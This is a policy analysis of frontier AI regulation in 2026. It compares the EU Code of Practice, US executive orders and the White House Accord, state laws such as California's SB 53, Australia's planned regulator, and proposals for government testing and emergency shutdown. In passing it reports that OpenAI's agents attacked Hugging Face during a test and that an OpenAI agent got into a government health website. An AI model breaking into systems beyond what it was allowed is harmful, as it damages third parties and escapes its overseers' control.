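The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote after consulting companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

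A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. If it fails to do so, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

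The Act also provides for a collective failure. The Commission could impose its own common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the EU's AI Office judged it inadequate. The experts missed their original deadline of 2 May 2025 but published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Commission could have stepped in. The Commission then accepted it as adequate.

The EU has all five parts in some form, which makes it the strongest current AI backstop. One weakness is that the Commission is allowed but not required to write common rules, and no deadline would force it to replace a code that later became useless. Another is that the Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, so nobody knows how willing it will be to fine a large American company, especially if the US government objects.

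### Washington's cancelled and stalled orders

American policy in 2026 shows how easily an industry can weaken a threat of regulation before it becomes law. In May, President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which labs would have given the government up to 90 days' access to their strongest models before release. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the leaked draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) adds that the draft contained no civil or criminal penalties for labs that declined.

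Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute, after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him that morning to object. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which carries an AFP report, Sacks had begun to worry the night before that officials could one day make the voluntary review mandatory. This matches the case in the bargaining model where a lab refuses an undemanding voluntary scheme because the scheme makes a law more likely. Reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also talked Trump out of signing are less certain, since Musk and Meta both denied it.

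Trump signed a milder version of the AI executive order in June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that labs are asked for about a month of access instead of 90 days. The order sets no penalty for labs that decline, and no stricter rule applies if they all do.

In August, officials circulated a draft order for an industry-run regulator, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by the end of the month (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Zuckerberg had raised concerns about the plan in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* reports that he urged Trump to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch views, but didn't ask him to drop the plan.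 With such appointees, the regulator would have existed but been unlikely to use its powers.

Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. "Binding" is too strong for the May draft, but Constantin is right that the proposals weakened. A 90-day period became about a month, and a request that three labs agree on standards among themselves replaced the plan for a regulator.

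### The White House Accord

The government's next step was the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It has four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check those controls, to hire an independent outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee the work.

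The Accord is closer to a set of separate promises than a group scheme. Its text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, states the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agree to meet regularly to work on standards, but none is accountable for another's conduct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor or test method, so the six audits may be impossible to compare. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

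CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim to" have its board committee review its compliance. These dates make the promises much easier to check, since anyone can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor.

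The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that hired no auditor would face little more than criticism. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have a case if a company falsely claimed to have passed an audit. Even if all six companies ignored the Accord, its text offers only the remark that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", with no event or date for doing so.

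The government has not built an agency to enforce the Accord either. Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is a task force that will consult companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department also has a task force, which will coordinate enforcement of existing law and advise on new laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

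The administration does have one very strong power, which is to block models. Its export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that officials regularly prevent releases on criteria they have not specified. The government's pyramid therefore has persuasion at the bottom, an improvised ban at the top, and almost nothing between them. Labs can't easily tell what conduct would trigger a ban, so the threat gives them little guidance on how to behave.

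### State laws and the new Congress

State laws have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits.

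These laws turn a company's own promises into legal duties, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by enforced self-regulation. But they don't require the state to approve the company's framework first. A developer can write an undemanding framework and follow it, or weaken a good one as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A lab that saved $10 million by skipping a promised test would be $9 million better off after paying California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, although prosecutors might be able to prove several.

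None of the three laws has a trigger for the industry as a whole. If every developer's framework proved too weak, lawmakers would have to pass a new bill.

Congress could weaken these laws or build on them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, would stop states from adding certain duties of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but has not published the text. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns against canceling the state laws years before the federal tests that should replace them exist. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state law in force until an official certified that its federal replacement worked.

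Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. The attack began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The conditions for issuing an order need redrafting so that they clearly cover such an attack.

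Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will try to set new limits on AI but struggle to pass them. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto. A federal law is therefore more likely than it was in the summer but still far from certain, which gives the labs a moderate incentive to make the Accord work. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also gained full control of six more of them.

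### Australia's plan and the Paris call

The Australian government wants to skip the voluntary stage. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it would legislate mandatory protections and create a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in the country. The same day, it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published safety frameworks, and compliance with updated standards.

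Australia has announced a rule and an enforcer but has no law yet to give them force. A firm that failed to comply would face "significant penalties", but the government has not yet said how large they would be, which companies they would cover, or when the law would start. It has accepted a recommendation to explore limits on how officials can use the information in a lab's incident report. Such limits would encourage labs to report their failures, though they could also protect a lab that reported something it should have prevented.

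The Paris call for AI safety and security has no enforcer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies have signed it. The companies say they will allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. A signatory that broke its word might be embarrassed, but the declaration gives no government a new power to punish it.

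The arrangements differ most in what they would do about a failure by everyone:

| Arrangement | If one firm fails | If the whole industry fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission can fine the firm and restrict its model under the AI Act | The Commission may impose common rules |
| US order of June 2026 | No penalty | No fallback |
| White House Accord | Criticism, and perhaps a case for deceiving customers | Congress might legislate, with no trigger or date |
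| State laws | State penalties, such as up to $1 million per violation in California | A legislature would have to pass a new law |
| Australia's plan | "Significant penalties", amount undecided | The regulator would already be in charge, if Parliament passes the law |
| Paris call | Criticism | Signatories would discuss a joint response |

### Does self-regulation delay the law or prepare it?

Some supporters of self-regulation say openly that they want it to keep the government out. Zhang (张) reports in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* that Sacks wants voluntary AI ratings modelled on film ratings, and that he credits the film industry's standards with heading off much more intrusive government intervention. He is probably right about the history, but the film studios were responding to a real threat. They adopted their ratings in 1968, months after the Supreme Court confirmed that states could keep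 some material from children. Sacks has been working to remove the equivalent threat for AI.

A voluntary scheme can also delay a law in less obvious ways, by letting politicians say that somebody is dealing with the problem and by occupying experts who might otherwise be drafting a bill. British newspapers used IPSO's existence as an argument against section 40. Critics could reasonably expect the labs to use the Accord, and later SAFA, in the same way.

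The opposite argument is that lawmakers can't write good rules for something nobody has tried. NERC gave Congress a set of standards and the staff to enforce them. California's law requires companies to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic and others had already invented, and OpenAI now wants Congress to copy the state laws. On this view, an outside auditor that a company hires for the Accord in December will be useful to whoever drafts a mandatory audit law next year.

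Opponents of regulation also seem to expect voluntary testing to lead to compulsory testing. Sacks objected to the voluntary order because it might have led to a mandatory one, and Zhang reports a similar fear among critics of the FINRA-style plan. If both sides expect this, voluntary testing probably does make a law easier to pass.

The electricity industry's voluntary standards made the 2005 law better, but they may also have delayed it for decades. Such preparation is useful only if the law eventually arrives, so the law's start date matters more than whether the labs or the government write the first draft. Voluntary schemes also prepare for legislation best when they produce public evidence, because Congress learns very little from an audit whose results stay with the company's board.

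### Government testing from the start

Several proposals would have the government test models from the outset, so they need no trigger. They differ in what happens after a model fails. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. With the five testers in the earlier example, half of all models might be released before their tests were finished. The plan would also hold developers liable for severe harm, but Khan finds that it does not define this liability. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block a model that failed, or reverse its release.

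A more detailed plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Unlike the state laws, the plan would set a federal minimum for those frameworks. The regulator could raise the minimum as safety research improved but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

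Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. At first they would do all the examinations, which would mean 25 per round with five labs and five kinds of risk. If a market of competent private auditors emerged, each developer would also choose an auditor for each kind of risk, bringing the total to 50. Later, a second private auditor, assigned by the government, could take over much of the government's routine work. The government would always do some examinations itself and would alone decide whether a framework was adequate, so that it never had to rely entirely on the auditors.

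ARI would also let named senior officials stop a dangerous model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or about to happen. The FINRA case cast doubt on emergency bans by private bodies, but this order should be easier to defend because public officials would issue it.

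That standard of evidence would be hard to meet with results as inconclusive as those of Anthropic's biology tests. ARI deals with this by requiring each framework to state when the developer must stop. If the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work stops until they settle the dispute. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which can do the most to resolve it. But it also gives officials a great deal of power, and a slow or hostile regulator could hold up a safe model for months.

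The main practical objection to testing from the outset is that the government doesn't yet have the staff to do it. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and compares the examiners it proposes to the teams that the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Khan thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

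Even ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is a sensible precaution with a technology that changes this quickly, but it means supporters of regulation would have to lobby to keep it, when usually opponents have to lobby to repeal it. The labs' allies could end regulation just by preventing a renewal vote, whereas in 2026 they had to stop a president from signing an order to keep it out.
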